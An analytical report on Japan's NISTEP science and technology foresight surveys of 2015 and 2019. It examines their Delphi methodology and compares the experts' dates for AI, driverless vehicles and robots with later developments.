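# When Japanese experts expected AI milestones: the NISTEP foresight surveys of 2015 and 2019

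## How did the surveys produce their dates, and can the two rounds be compared?

In Japan's science and technology foresight surveys, thousands of specialists estimate when particular technologies will exist and when the country will use them. The series began in 1971, with a new round about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), has run the surveys since the fifth round in 1992. The 10th survey came out in 2015 and the 11th in 2019. Both predate ChatGPT, so their dates show what specialists expected of artificial intelligence before the recent surge in language models.

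A 1995 law gave Japan a five-year Science and Technology Basic Plan, and NISTEP times each survey to be ready when officials draft the next plan. The 11th survey informed the sixth plan. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 S&T Foresight 2019 総合報告書* (2019), the main report on the 11th survey, also describes a change in approach around 2000, from imagining the future society that technology might produce to starting with the society Japan wanted and looking for technology to match. The 11th survey used both approaches and combined workshops, scenarios and a questionnaire. Its dates come from the questionnaire.

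### What the experts had to date

That questionnaire is a Delphi survey, which puts the same questions to the same people at least twice. Before answering again, respondents see how the group answered the first time and may revise their own answers. Some move towards the majority, which narrows the spread of opinion. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method and named it after the ancient Greek oracle at Delphi. The method appeals most for long-range forecasts, where expert judgement may be the only evidence.

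Committees of specialists write the topics, each a short description of one technology or social change. For each topic, respondents rate its importance, judge Japan's competitiveness, choose policy measures and give two dates.

Technological realization is the point at which a topic works technically somewhere in the world, though it is enough for researchers in a laboratory to see how to build the technology. For basic science, it is when researchers have explained the principle or phenomenon. Social realization is the point at which the technology is available as a product or service in Japan or, for some topics, is widespread there. Projects abroad count if Japan leads them. For topics that concern a law, an ethical norm or public agreement, social realization means that the law, norm or agreement is in place.

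### Two designs

For the 10th survey, people registered on a website and chose which sub-fields to answer. They rated their expertise on each topic and skipped any topic for which they chose "none". Some respondents were experts only in a loose sense. On average, about six in ten respondents to a topic rated their expertise as low, meaning they had read specialist literature on it or heard specialists talk about it. NISTEP still considered this group more specialised than earlier ones, because half of them answered in only one sub-field.

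NISTEP then broke with its own practice by publishing the first answers as the result, though it still ran the usual repeat. Yoshiko Yokoo and Hitoshi Koshiba explain why in a follow-up analysis, *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析* (2016). Answers converge when the questions are repeated, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, some respondents to a survey had pointed to an early breakthrough, but the pooled result showed no trace of their answers. The full spread of first answers seemed more useful to a government looking for innovation.

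The 11th survey returned to the traditional procedure, according to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the early release of results for information and communication technology (ICT).

| | 10th survey | 11th survey |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 932 in eight fields | 702 in seven fields |
| ICT topics | 114, with services as a separate field | 107, services included |
| First questionnaire | September 2014, 4,309 people | February–March 2019, 6,697 people |
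| Repeat | October 2014, 1,933 people | May–June 2019, 5,352 people |
| Published result | First answers | Repeat answers |
| Form of a date | Any single year up to 2050 | A five-year band |
| Company and other respondents | 36% | 15% |
| University respondents | 49% | 67% |

The two rounds also used different importance scales and different lists of policy measures.

Recruitment probably explains part of the change in who answered. For the 11th survey, NISTEP sent requests to more than 100,000 people through researchmap, a national database of researchers, and university respondents came to dominate the sample. In ICT, the share of company and other respondents fell from 40% to 22%. People in companies are closer to product launches than academics are, so the change matters most for the social realization dates, though it is hard to say whether it would make them earlier or later. The 11th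 survey has larger samples for AI. Each topic in its sub-field on data science and AI drew between 194 and 252 answers, compared with an average of 84 per ICT topic in the 10th.

### From answers to a single year

In the 10th survey, respondents first chose between "already realized", "will be realized", "will not be realized" and "don't know". Only those who chose "will be realized" gave a year. NISTEP took the median of those years as the date, and the first and third quartiles mark the range.

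In an invented example, eleven people answer one topic. One picks "already realized", one "will not be realized" and two "don't know". The other seven give 2018, 2020, 2020, 2025, 2025, 2030 and 2040. The median is the fourth of these, 2025, and the quartiles are the second and sixth, 2020 and 2030. Changing the 2040 answer to 2050 would not affect the median or quartiles, and neither do the four people who gave no year. If the "already realized" answer had counted as an early date, the median would have been midway between 2020 and 2025.

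A topic could therefore receive a date even when many respondents did not expect it to be realized. One topic in the 10th survey described a brain-like computer with 10 billion artificial neurons and processing power equal to a human brain's. Its dates were 2024 for technological realization and 2030 for social realization, yet only 41% of respondents thought that it had reached social realization or ever would. The ICT chapter summary in NISTEP's *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測* (2015) warns that the dates leave out "will not be realized" and "don't know" answers, and that these were common for quite a few topics.

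Respondents to the 11th survey chose from a single list: already realized, 2025 or earlier, five-year bands from 2026–2030 to 2046–2050, 2051 or later, will not be realized, and don't know. The published dates are single years, which NISTEP calls medians in the notes under its result tables, without explaining how it converted bands to years or treated "already realized" answers. It probably used the usual method, which assumes that answers are spread evenly within each band. For example, if 30 of 100 people choose 2025 or earlier, 40 choose 2026–2030 and 30 choose something later, the fiftieth answer falls halfway through the middle band, so the median is the middle of 2028.

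The forecast dates are close together. For technological realization, 84 of the 107 ICT topics fall in 2026–2030. For social realization, 59 fall in that period and another 45 in 2031–2035. All eleven topics on data science and AI have technological dates between 2024 and 2029, although they range from software tools for beginners to a theory of why deep learning works. A gap of one or two years between two topics is therefore weak evidence that the respondents thought one of them harder.

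### What can move a date when nobody changes their mind

Repetition is the best-documented cause. Because the 10th survey kept both sets of answers, Yokoo and Koshiba could compare them. They counted a date as changed if the median moved by more than a year. The date for technological realization moved later for 22% of topics and earlier for 6%, and the date for social realization moved later for 25% and earlier for 6%. The moves to later dates were typically two or three years. Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (2015) note in *中長期的な科学技術予測における専門家見解の収れん傾向*, a conference paper on the same data, that previous rounds had shown the same drift towards later dates.

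Yokoo and Koshiba found that distant dates were especially likely to change. Of the 66 topics whose technological realization was first expected in 2026 or later, 17 moved later by more than a year in the repeat and 13 moved earlier by more than a year. Of the 245 topics first expected in 2020, 84 moved later by more than a year and one moved earlier. Dates of 2025 changed much less often, with 35 of 362 moving later and 26 earlier.

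Some of this drift arises because only 45% of the first respondents answered again, and those who did had tended to give later dates from the start. When Yokoo and Koshiba restricted the comparison to people who answered both times, the share of topics moving later fell to 16% for technological realization and 17% for social realization, and the share moving earlier rose to 8% and 10%, respectively. So answering a second time does move dates later, but by less than the raw comparison suggests. Because the 10th survey published answers from before this drift and the 11th published answers from after it, the 11th should show slightly later dates even if experts' opinions did not change.

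Round numbers can have the opposite effect. Respondents in the 10th survey could name any year but favoured 2020, 2025 and 2030, and 607 of the 931 topics with both dates have a technological median of 2020 or 2025. If a group unanimously expected something in 2030, its date in the 10th survey would be 2030. In the 11th, the same people would all tick 2026–2030, and assuming an even spread within that band would give 2028, two years earlier only because the form of the question had changed.

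It matters more that revised answers in the 10th survey clustered around ten years ahead for technological realization and fifteen for social realization. NISTEP remarked that the ICT topics, written with 2050 in view, had drawn surprisingly early dates, and suspected that even specialists cannot judge with confidence beyond ten to fifteen years. If respondents partly use "about ten years" to mean "not soon", the date they give depends on when they answer, roughly 2025 for someone answering in 2014 and roughly 2030 for someone answering in 2019. A five-year delay between the rounds may then mean only that the technology still felt ten years off. The delay is a real change in the forecast, but it is weak evidence that anyone had reassessed the technology and found it harder.

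Changes in wording also make the surveys harder to compare. The 10th survey replaced the phrase "social realization" with "social implementation" but kept the same definition. The expected gap between the two kinds of realization then shrank. It was five years or less for 92% of topics, compared with 69% in NISTEP's recalculation for the 9th survey. NISTEP thought respondents might have seen barriers falling, or the new phrase might have made them think less about widespread use. The 11th survey went back to "social realization", which could have lengthened the gap again.

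The wording of the topics changed as well. Both rounds included a topic on society reaching agreement about the relationship between people and machines, with new laws for machines and a stable economy in which the two coexist. The 10th survey's version referred to robots and added that machines would come to contribute 40% of the economy. The 11th survey's version covered both AI and robots and left out the 40%. Dropping that figure should have made the condition easier to meet, but the dates moved from 2025/2030 to 2035/2035.

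Repetition and five-year bands cannot explain a ten-year shift in the technological date, but most differences between the rounds are smaller. Where two topics closely match, the change of method alone could produce a shift of two or three years, and a shift of about five years fits the rolling ten-year horizon. Larger shifts deserve more attention, provided that the wording stayed the same.

### How many topics were about AI?

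A keyword search for AI finds 6 topics in the 10th survey, 29 in the 11th and 44 in the 12th. Because the 11th had fewer topics overall than the 10th, AI's share of the list grew faster than the count, from under 1% to about 4%.

Much of the difference is in vocabulary. The 10th survey had one sub-field called artificial intelligence and another on computer vision and language processing, but most of the topics in them described an ability without using the term. Similarly, of the 11th survey's eleven topics under data science and AI, only the one on standardising AI development tools uses it. A search for the term would miss the other ten, which include natural conversation, image processing, speech recognition and the theory of deep learning. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the experts had to judge, though it is a fair guide to how fashionable the term had become.

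### How earlier rounds turned out

NISTEP has reviewed its older forecasts, and Yokoo and Koshiba report that about two thirds of the topics in the first five rounds have come about. They take this as a sign that the method is useful. They date the fifth round to 1982, but NISTEP's own history gives 1992, so it is not quite certain which rounds the figure covers.

Two thirds is a respectable share for forecasts that reach decades ahead, but a technology that arrived fifteen years late would still count as a success. The committees also chose topics that they hoped or expected to see realized, which makes a high score easier to reach than with a random list of inventions.

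## When did the experts expect driverless vehicles and general-purpose robots?

In 2014 the survey asked experts about only one self-driving technology, automated driving on suitable roads under the driver's supervision. Respondents expected it to work somewhere in the world in 2020 and to be available in Japan in 2025 (2020/2025 for short). Of the 84 who answered, 2.4% thought the technology would never work and 7.1% thought Japan would never adopt it.

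Engineers describe such systems on a scale set by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2, which includes the supervised car of 2014, it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a driver to take over, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a person could.

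Kayoko Hara, who wrote the commentary on cars in NISTEP's full report on the 10th survey, expected the technology to advance until 2030 but could not see how it would enter everyday use. Hara wrote that if the final stage is entirely driverless traffic, the steps toward it are very hard to lay out. Respondents said the supervised car still needed much cheaper sensors (especially laser scanners), a way to write complex control software without defects, and a way to detect the driver's state.

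### The dates for driverless vehicles

By 2019, the questionnaire named the levels of driving automation. Respondents expected an urban Level 4 passenger service in 2025/2029 and Level 5 driving in 2030/2034.

The label of the Level 4 topic doesn't match its explanation. NISTEP explains in brackets that the system does all the driving but that a driver responds properly when the system requests help, which is Level 3 on the SAE scale. Respondents who went by the label were therefore predicting when taxis would run with nobody in the driver's seat, while those who went by the explanation were predicting when taxis would drive themselves with an attentive driver on board.

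These respondents rated themselves far better informed than those of 2014. On the Level 4 topic, 34% claimed high expertise, compared with 5% for the supervised car. They were also less likely to work in industry, as the share of company and other respondents in the field had fallen from 43% to 24%.

The 11th survey covered other vehicles too, partly in the transport field and partly in NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報 ＜ICT・アナリティクス・サービス分野＞* (2019).

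| Topic | Survey | Technological/social date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving on suitable roads | 10th | 2020/2025 | 84 |
| Level 4 passenger service in cities | 11th | 2025/2029 | 62 |
| Level 5 driving, with no limit on place | 11th | 2030/2034 | 59 |
| Automated vehicles and drones for local transport and logistics | 11th | 2027/2031 | 71 |
| Driverless tractors, with precision farming | 11th | 2026/2027 | 176 |
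| Driverless trains on lines with level crossings | 11th | 2026/2029 | 59 |
| Crewless merchant ships | 11th | 2027/2031 | 58 |
| Pilotless airliners | 11th | 2028/2032 | 54 |
| Flying cars or passenger drones in cities | 11th | 2029/2033 | 59 |

For most of these vehicles, the experts expected use in Japan to begin about four years after the technology first worked. Tractors are the exception, with a gap of one year, perhaps because they work in fields with little traffic.

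The dates depend less on difficulty than one might hope. Respondents put a supervised car six years ahead in 2014 and a Level 4 service six years ahead in 2019. Real progress between the surveys could explain this, but the aircraft forecasts are harder to explain that way. In the 10th survey, respondents expected the technology for a single-pilot airliner in 2025, eleven years ahead, and its use in Japan in 2030, though a fifth thought Japan would never use it. In the 11th, they expected the technology for an airliner with no pilot in nine years.

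One transport topic kept almost the same wording in both surveys. It describes a seamless system in which older people can travel alone from door to door, and it does not require automation. Its technological date moved from 2023 to 2028, the same five years that separate the surveys, as it would if respondents always placed it the same number of years ahead. Its social date moved only one year, from 2030 to 2031.

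The 10th survey includes three pairs of nearly identical transport topics, which give a rough test of how much the dates vary by chance. Two of these topics, for example, both describe communication between vehicles to prevent collisions at blind junctions. Within each pair, the technological dates differ by at most a year and the social dates by at most two. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the five-year gap between Level 4 and Level 5 probably reflects a real difference in expectation.

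### What happened on the roads

Cars that drive themselves under a driver's supervision arrived well before the forecast dates. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, and in August 2016 Nissan began selling a family van in Japan that could steer and keep its distance within a single motorway lane. If that counts as automated driving under the survey topic, the forecast date for social realization was nine years too late. If the topic requires the driver's hands to be off the wheel, the forecast was still six years too late, because Nissan had such a car on sale in Japan in 2019.

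Driverless taxis also arrived before their technological date of 2025. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The Chinese company Baidu began charging for such rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The experts' date for the world was therefore two to five years too late, depending on how urban a service must be to count.

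Japan's revised Road Traffic Act has allowed licensed Level 4 services since April 2023. The first began the next month in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where small carts follow about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 km/h. In December 2024 a bus company in Matsuyama started a Level 4 service on less than a kilometre of public road. Waymo's cars began collecting data in Tokyo in April 2025, with human drivers. Japan therefore had licensed driverless transport six years before 2029, but the Eiheiji carts can do much less than a taxi that can cross a city, so the social date for the full topic is still open.

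No car has reached Level 5, which means being able to drive itself everywhere. Robotaxis run only in areas their operators have chosen, and the operators have expanded one city at a time. A service can grow very large this way without its cars ever reaching Level 5, so the 2030 date looks early.

Japan's short bus routes provide the kind of service described in the local transport topic (2027/2031), but on a small scale. Delivery is at a similar stage. Japan allowed small, remotely supervised robots on its pavements in April 2023, and Uber Eats began using them in part of Tokyo in 2024. By then, Starship Technologies' robots had made millions of deliveries abroad, many of them on university campuses. The technology works in Japan and elsewhere, but neither the robots nor the bus routes yet sustain a rural transport network, which was the topic's stated purpose.

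Driverless tractors were closer to the market than the respondents' dates suggest. The Japanese farm machinery maker Kubota began trial sales of one in 2017, two years before the 11th survey, though a person had to supervise it from nearby. In 2022, John Deere announced a tractor that farmers can leave alone in the field. The technological date of 2026 was therefore late for the tractor. But the topic also includes the spread of precision farming, which uses sensors to guide how farmers treat each part of a field, and that is a slower change on Japan's many small farms. The social date of 2027 fits the sale of these machines better than their general use.

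### A robot that starts as an infant

The most demanding robot in either survey appears in the 10th. It starts with the perception, basic learning ability and physical ability of a small child, then acquires the work skills of an adult through human teaching and information from its surroundings. Its dates were 2030/2037.

According to NISTEP's full report, only 56% of respondents expected the robot to be realized technically, and 48% expected it to be realized socially, meaning used in Japan. These shares matter as much as the dates because only people who expected the robot gave a year. If 100 people answered in the same proportions, 56 would expect the robot to work, and half of those, about 28, would name 2030 or earlier, or more if many chose exactly 2030. The year by which 50 of the 100 expect a working robot is probably well after 2030, because reaching 50 takes nearly nine-tenths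 of the 56 answers. There is no such year for use in Japan, since only 48 of the 100 expect it at all.

The same calculation hardly changes the forecast for the supervised car. About 92% of respondents expected that technology, so roughly 46% of all respondents expected it by 2020. A reader who saw only the two medians would think the experts were equally sure of both.

Some of the missing answers came from people who chose "don't know" rather than from sceptics. Respondents also scored each topic for uncertainty. A high score meant that success depended heavily on chance and that researchers should try several methods and expect failures. The robot scored 3.26 on a scale of 1 to 4, the thirteenth highest of 932 topics, compared with an average of 2.6. Opinion on the robot was typical of the 100 most uncertain topics, for which an average of 58% of respondents expected technological realization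 and 53% expected social realization.

The brain-like computer dated 2024/2030 was also an uncertain prospect. Only 56% of respondents expected it to work technically, and its uncertainty score of 3.33 equalled that of a space elevator. It is unclear why its technological date came six years before the robot's. Perhaps respondents thought of it mainly as hardware, which they could project from the growth of existing chips, and gave less weight to the requirement that it match a human brain.

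The date for that computer has passed. In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest system built from its brain-inspired chips, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections. It had about a ninth of the neurons and little more than a thousandth of the 100 trillion connections in the topic. The large advances in AI came from neural networks run as software on graphics processors, so the missed date is weak evidence of how well the experts foresaw AI's abilities.

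### Robots for particular jobs

The infant-like robot has no successor in the 11th survey. Most of its robots have a set job, and respondents gave them earlier dates:

| Topic in the 11th survey | Technological/social date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that inspect buildings and infrastructure where human inspection is costly or dangerous | 2025/2027 | 191 |
| Working robots that make factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries unstaffed | 2026/2029 | 156 |
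| Robots that support the thinking and movement of older people and people with mild disabilities | 2028/2030 | 175 |
| Life-size personal or telepresence robots that shop or meet people on someone's behalf | 2029/2031 | 167 |

These dates are for robots that need less general ability than the general-purpose robots forecast for 2030/2037, so they don't show that experts had moved that forecast earlier. An inspection robot needs to do one thing well, often in a place its operators already know. The life-size robot sounds more general, but it is a telepresence robot, so the person controlling it from elsewhere can supply the judgement.

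Even a small change in a robot's task can change the expected date. Respondents in the transport and construction field expected robots and sensors that inspect a structure, diagnose the fault and report it in 2028/2029. The date for the technology is three years later than that for the inspection robot in the table, perhaps because diagnosis is harder than collecting images. Different groups also answered the two topics, with 42 people answering the one on diagnosis.

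Where the two surveys did ask about similar work, the newer dates are later.

| Area | 10th survey | 11th survey |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Support system that lets older and disabled people live an ordinary life without human carers: 2025/2028 | Robots that support thinking and movement: 2028/2030 |
| Construction | Intelligent robot that works in place of people on building sites: 2020/2025 | Unmanned machines that build from design data and respond to changes on site: 2028/2031 |
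| Disasters | Robot that identifies and rescues survivors: 2025/2029 | Robot that can move by itself in unknown surroundings: 2031/2034 |

The wording differs in every row, and in care and disaster response the 11th survey set the easier task. Its disaster-response machine only has to cross unknown ground, while the earlier rescue robot has to find people and carry them out, yet the newer machine's technological date is six years later. The change of method or a rolling ten-year horizon can't easily explain the eight-year shift in construction, although only 32 people answered the newer topic. Together, the rows suggest that experts had become more cautious about robots working in places that have not been prepared for them.

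### What robots do now

Job-specific robots are common in Japan and elsewhere. Drones and climbing robots photograph bridges and industrial plants, though engineers usually still interpret the pictures. This meets the technological date of 2025 for inspection, and products were available in Japan before 2027. In construction, Kajima, a large Japanese builder, has used automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers at the Naruse dam in Akita prefecture since 2020, with a few people monitoring them from a control room. This matches the 10th survey's technological date if repetitive work on a closed site is enough, but robots had not generally replaced building workers by 2025.

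Shops and restaurants show why the "unstaffed" condition is hard to meet. By the end of 2022 the Japanese restaurant group Skylark had about 3,000 robots carrying food to tables, but staff still load the trays and clean up. The convenience-store chain FamilyMart announced in 2022 that it would put robots in 300 shops to restock drinks, with remote operators to help when a robot fails. Fully automated warehouses and factories exist, in Japan and abroad, for products that suit them. The technological date of 2026 is about right for these separate applications. But the topic describes their wide use across the food, service and logistics industries, which has not happened in Japan or abroad.

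Telepresence came to Japan earlier than expected, on a small scale. Since 2021, a café in Tokyo has employed people with severe disabilities who serve customers through robots they control from home or hospital. The café meets much of the topic's description ten years before the social date of 2031, but the topic also requires such robots to become common.

Humanoid robots have moved from demonstrations to paid work, but only on narrow tasks. In 2024 the American company Agility Robotics put its two-legged robot Digit to work moving containers in a warehouse in Georgia. In October 2025 the company 1X began offering buyers a household robot, NEO, which relied on a remote human operator for chores it had not learned. Research robots are more flexible. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though not reliably.

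Such robots do learn partly from human teaching, as the 10th survey's topic requires, because people guide their arms through a task many times. But developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, rather than with a robot that knows as little as an infant, and then add physical skills. The resulting robot can name the tools in a workshop but may still struggle to use most of them. No robot has an adult's range of work skills, and meeting the technological date of 2030 would require very fast progress in handling objects. The date for Japan is 2037, though more than half of the respondents did not expect the country to have such a robot at all.

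## How important did the experts think AI was, and what did they want government to do?

Respondents to both surveys rated how important each topic was, but NISTEP changed the scale between the two. In the 10th survey, the options were very high (4 points), high (3), low (2) and very low (1). The 11th added a middle option, "neither" (0), and used a scale from +2 for very high to −2 for very low. In both surveys, a topic's importance score is the average of its ratings.

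A raw score of 1.5 is therefore very low in the 10th survey and very high in the 11th. Rescaling corrects for that, but not for the lack of a middle option in the 10th survey. In 2014, people without a strong view had to lean one way or choose "don't know", and nobody can tell how many would have chosen "neither". The question also changed. In the 10th survey, importance meant a topic's overall importance for science, technology and society, while in the 11th it meant importance to Japan today for reaching a desirable society in thirty years' time.

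### An index from 0 to 100

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, put the AI topics of nine surveys on one index from 0 to 100. They give no formula, but their figures fit the simplest one, which turns the lowest possible score into 0 and the highest into 100. For the 11th survey, that means adding 2 to the score and dividing by 4. The topic on AI, robots and connected devices to relieve the shortage of farm workers scored 1.57:

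(1.57 + 2) ÷ 4 × 100 = 89

For the 10th survey, it means subtracting 1, dividing by 3 and multiplying by 100. An AI referee for football and other sports scored 2.63, which converts to 54. Both results match the published index.

Identical answers give different index values in the two surveys. If every respondent answers "high", the index is 67 in the 10th survey and 75 in the 11th. If everyone answers "low", it is 33 and 25. Kishimoto and Tomizawa conclude that the importance of AI topics has tended to rise. On their index, the six topics that mention AI in the 10th survey average 65, against about 74 for those in the 11th. The conversion alone can add up to eight points, which could account for most of that increase, so a topic's rank within its own survey is a safer guide.

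### Which kinds of AI mattered most

In the 11th survey, the farm-labour topic ranked first of the 107 ICT topics. Inspection robots ranked third, and support robots for older and disabled people were joint fourth. The highest-ranked AI method, extracting information from free text and conversation, was twelfth. Natural conversation was 38th, and generating convincing text, images and sound was joint 69th.

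| Topic in the 11th survey | Importance | Japan's competitiveness | Chose training people | Chose legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to relieve farm labour shortages | 1.57 | 0.27 | 76% | 46% |
| Robots that inspect buildings and infrastructure | 1.50 | 0.73 | 66% | 54% |
| Support robots for older and disabled people | 1.47 | 0.78 | 66% | 75% |
| Extracting information from text and conversation | 1.28 | 0.03 | 66% | 27% |
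| Automated local transport and logistics | 1.25 | 0.21 | 61% | 75% |
| Unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries | 1.24 | 0.54 | 52% | 74% |
| Natural conversation | 0.98 | 0.14 | 64% | 27% |
| Theory of deep learning | 0.97 | 0.05 | 73% | 15% |
| Social agreement on people and machines | 0.95 | −0.08 | 60% | 71% |
| Generated text, images and sound | 0.74 | 0.04 | 69% | 26% |
| About 30% of working-age people not working | 0.46 | −0.25 | 50% | 59% |

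The last two columns give the share of respondents who chose each measure for social realization.

Experts were asked about importance for a desirable society, and that wording probably helped the top-ranked topics. Japan has an ageing population, too few farm workers and a great deal of old infrastructure, so topics that named these problems were more obviously important than topics that named a technique, even one that would be used in farm machines or support robots. The low rank of generated media still looks wrong in hindsight, since systems that write text and make pictures were in mass use within four years.

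In the 10th survey, AI had the lowest average importance of the twelve ICT sub-fields, at 2.93 compared with 3.29 for the whole field. Computer vision and language processing scored 3.25. NISTEP noted the gap between the experts' ratings and the public attention AI was receiving.

The average was low largely because of the topics the committee chose. A system that lets older and disabled people live without human carers scored 3.71, and a robot for dangerous maintenance work 3.65, both well above the average for the field. But the nine AI topics also included software that understands typical scenes in television dramas (2.67), the sports referee (2.63), an assistant that proposes settlements in civil mediation (2.57) and a virtual actor (2.09). These four were among the five lowest-rated topics in ICT. The other five AI topics average about 3.28, almost exactly the average for the field.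 Toyoaki Nishida, who wrote the commentary on AI in NISTEP's full report on the 10th survey, also noticed that respondents gave low marks to narrow tasks. Nishida thought existing AI already had plenty of potential and that researchers should work much harder at putting it to use.

In the 11th survey, the sub-field on data science and AI ranked fifth of eleven, up from last place, with an average of 0.95 against 0.86 for all ICT topics. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because the newer sub-field included vision and language and no longer had the topics about a referee and an actor.

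### Competitiveness, uncertainty and ethics

Respondents to the 10th survey also scored topics on Japan's competitiveness, the uncertainty of the research, and how far researchers needed to consider ethics and public acceptance. ICT made up 12% of all topics but 24 of the 100 most important. It accounted for only 4 of the 100 topics in which Japan was most competitive, and three of those four concerned supercomputing. It also accounted for 21 of the 100 most uncertain topics and, counting ties, 27 of the 108 that raised the greatest ethical concern.

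| Average score in the 10th survey (1 to 4) | AI sub-field | All ICT | All 932 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2.93 | 3.29 | 3.2 |
| Japan's competitiveness | 2.70 | 2.79 | 2.9 |
| Uncertainty | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.6 |
| Ethical concern | 2.60 | 2.47 | 2.4 |

The mediation assistant is an extreme case, with the lowest competitiveness score in ICT (2.30) and high scores for uncertainty (3.08) and ethical concern (3.33). Many of the other topics with high ethics scores were about personal data rather than machines making decisions. The ICT topic with the highest ethics score (3.53) was a service that would analyse all of a person's health data to predict and prevent illness.

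NISTEP dropped the uncertainty and ethics scores from the 11th survey but kept competitiveness, now scored from −2 to +2. The nine topics on robotics and connected devices average 0.59, and the eleven on data science and AI average 0.07, close to neutral. The respondents evidently thought Japan was strong in machines but middling in the software that would run them. There is a hint of the same split in the 10th survey, where the maintenance robot scored 3.15 for competitiveness on the earlier scale.

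### Policy measures

In the 10th survey, respondents chose the measure that mattered most for each topic, once for technological realization and once for social realization. The options were people, resources, cooperation within Japan and abroad, a better operating environment, and other. In the 11th survey, they could choose any number of eight measures. For technological realization, these were training and securing people, research funding, research facilities, cooperation within Japan, international cooperation and standards, legal change, ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), and other. For social realization, business subsidies replaced research funding, and a better business environment replaced research facilities.

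The percentages from the two surveys therefore can't be compared directly. In the 10th survey, the shares for each topic add up to 100%. In the 11th, respondents ticked about three measures each for the technological realization of deep learning theory and about four for the social realization of support robots. So a share of 65% in the 10th survey shows a stronger preference than 79% in the 11th.

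Respondents to the 10th survey most often chose resources for technological realization in nearly every field, but in ICT they most often chose people. For instance, 65% chose people for a theory of computer systems that learn from their own experience. For social realization, the shares for people and resources were lower in every field, and the share for a better operating environment was higher. That share reached 78%, its highest in the survey, for a topic on driverless roads that would make logistics far more efficient.

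For AI methods in the 11th survey, training people was the most common choice or nearly so. It reached 79% for the technological realization of three topics: deep learning theory, learning from large and noisy data, and combining simulation with machine learning. Most respondents were university researchers, whose work includes training people, and this may have raised the figures. Respondents chose training nearly as often for robots. AI and robots differed more on legal change, which between 10% and 28% chose for the social realization of the eleven data science and AI topics, compared with 75% for support robots and for automated local transport.

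Respondents seem to have considered contact with the public when deciding whether a technology needed legal change. For unstaffed shops and deliveries, 74% chose it, compared with 54% for inspection robots and 51% for driverless tractors, both of which mostly work away from passers-by. The top choices for inspection robots were research funding (76%) and business subsidies (71%). Only 26% wanted legal change for generated text, images and sound, and the same share chose work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). Both figures look low now, after years of disputes over copyright and faked images.

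The 10th survey had no separate option for legal change, which probably came under the operating environment, so the prominence of law in the 11th does not show that experts had become keener on it. Masaru Kitsuregawa, who chaired the ICT committee, attributed the popularity of the operating environment option to clashes between new technology and existing rules. According to Sadao Kurohashi's commentary on vision and language, some respondents wanted copyright and privacy rules that would not obstruct data collection, and enough trained people to compete with foreign technology companies.

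### Work, and living with machines

One topic in the 11th survey describes a society in which AI automates most tasks and about 30% of working-age people do not work. Experts expected this to be technically possible in 2032 and a social reality in 2036. Among ICT topics, only quantum neural networks had a later date for social realization. The topic's importance score was 0.46, which ranked 95th of the 107 ICT topics.

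That score is hard to interpret. Respondents were judging importance for a desirable society, so those who dreaded mass unemployment and those who thought the matter trivial could both have answered "low". The topic's wording leaves unclear whether the 30% have been freed from work or have lost their jobs. It also gives no starting point for comparison. In 2024, about a fifth of Japanese people aged 15 to 64, including students and carers, had no job.

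Topics that described work more positively scored much higher. A move to flexible jobs that don't require going to an office scored 1.27 in the same survey. In the 12th survey, published in 2025, a topic on AI creating jobs and halving working hours scored 86 on Kishimoto and Tomizawa's index, compared with 62 for the 30% topic. A change of scale like the one between the 10th and 11th surveys could explain at most eight points of that 24-point gap.

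For the social realization of the 30% topic, 59% chose legal change and 52% chose ELSI. An unusually high 15% chose "other", compared with 2% to 7% for AI methods, perhaps because the list was designed for science policy and had nothing on taxes or income support.

The topic on social agreement about people and machines, which includes a new set of three laws for machines, had the highest ELSI share in ICT. For social realization, 69% of experts chose ELSI and 71% chose legal change. The 2014 version had the third-highest ethics score in the field (3.49), and its score for Japan's competitiveness (3.12) was among the ten highest in ICT. The 2019 version scored −0.08 for competitiveness. It is not obvious what it means for a country to be competitive at reaching an agreement. The 2014 topic mentioned only robots, so respondents may have been rating Japan's robot industry.

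Kazuo Iwano, who wrote the 10th survey's commentary on ICT and society, suspected that the early date for this topic, 2025/2030, reflected a need for agreement by then as much as a forecast. Agreement did not come by 2025. In May of that year, parliament passed Japan's first law on AI, which promotes research and use, carries no penalties, and leaves the relationship between people and machines largely unsettled. The 11th survey's date of 2035/2035 has not yet arrived.

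### The surveys in government documents

NISTEP meant the 11th survey to inform the next Basic Plan, but the clearest use of its results is in the government's science white paper for 2020. One chapter, MEXT's *2040年の未来予測*, describes an imagined 2040 in which driverless precision farming and safe automated driving are part of everyday life. Beside these scenes, it lists survey topics and their dates, including language processing, driverless tractors and Level 5 driving, with credit to NISTEP.

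The topics lost some detail in the white paper. The survey's language topic is about extracting wanted information from free text and conversation, but MEXT illustrates it with a system that turns speech into well-ordered writing. The tables link each topic to one of the United Nations' development goals but leave out the importance scores, the policy measures and the number of respondents. The white paper is also weak evidence that the survey had wider influence, because MEXT is NISTEP's own ministry.

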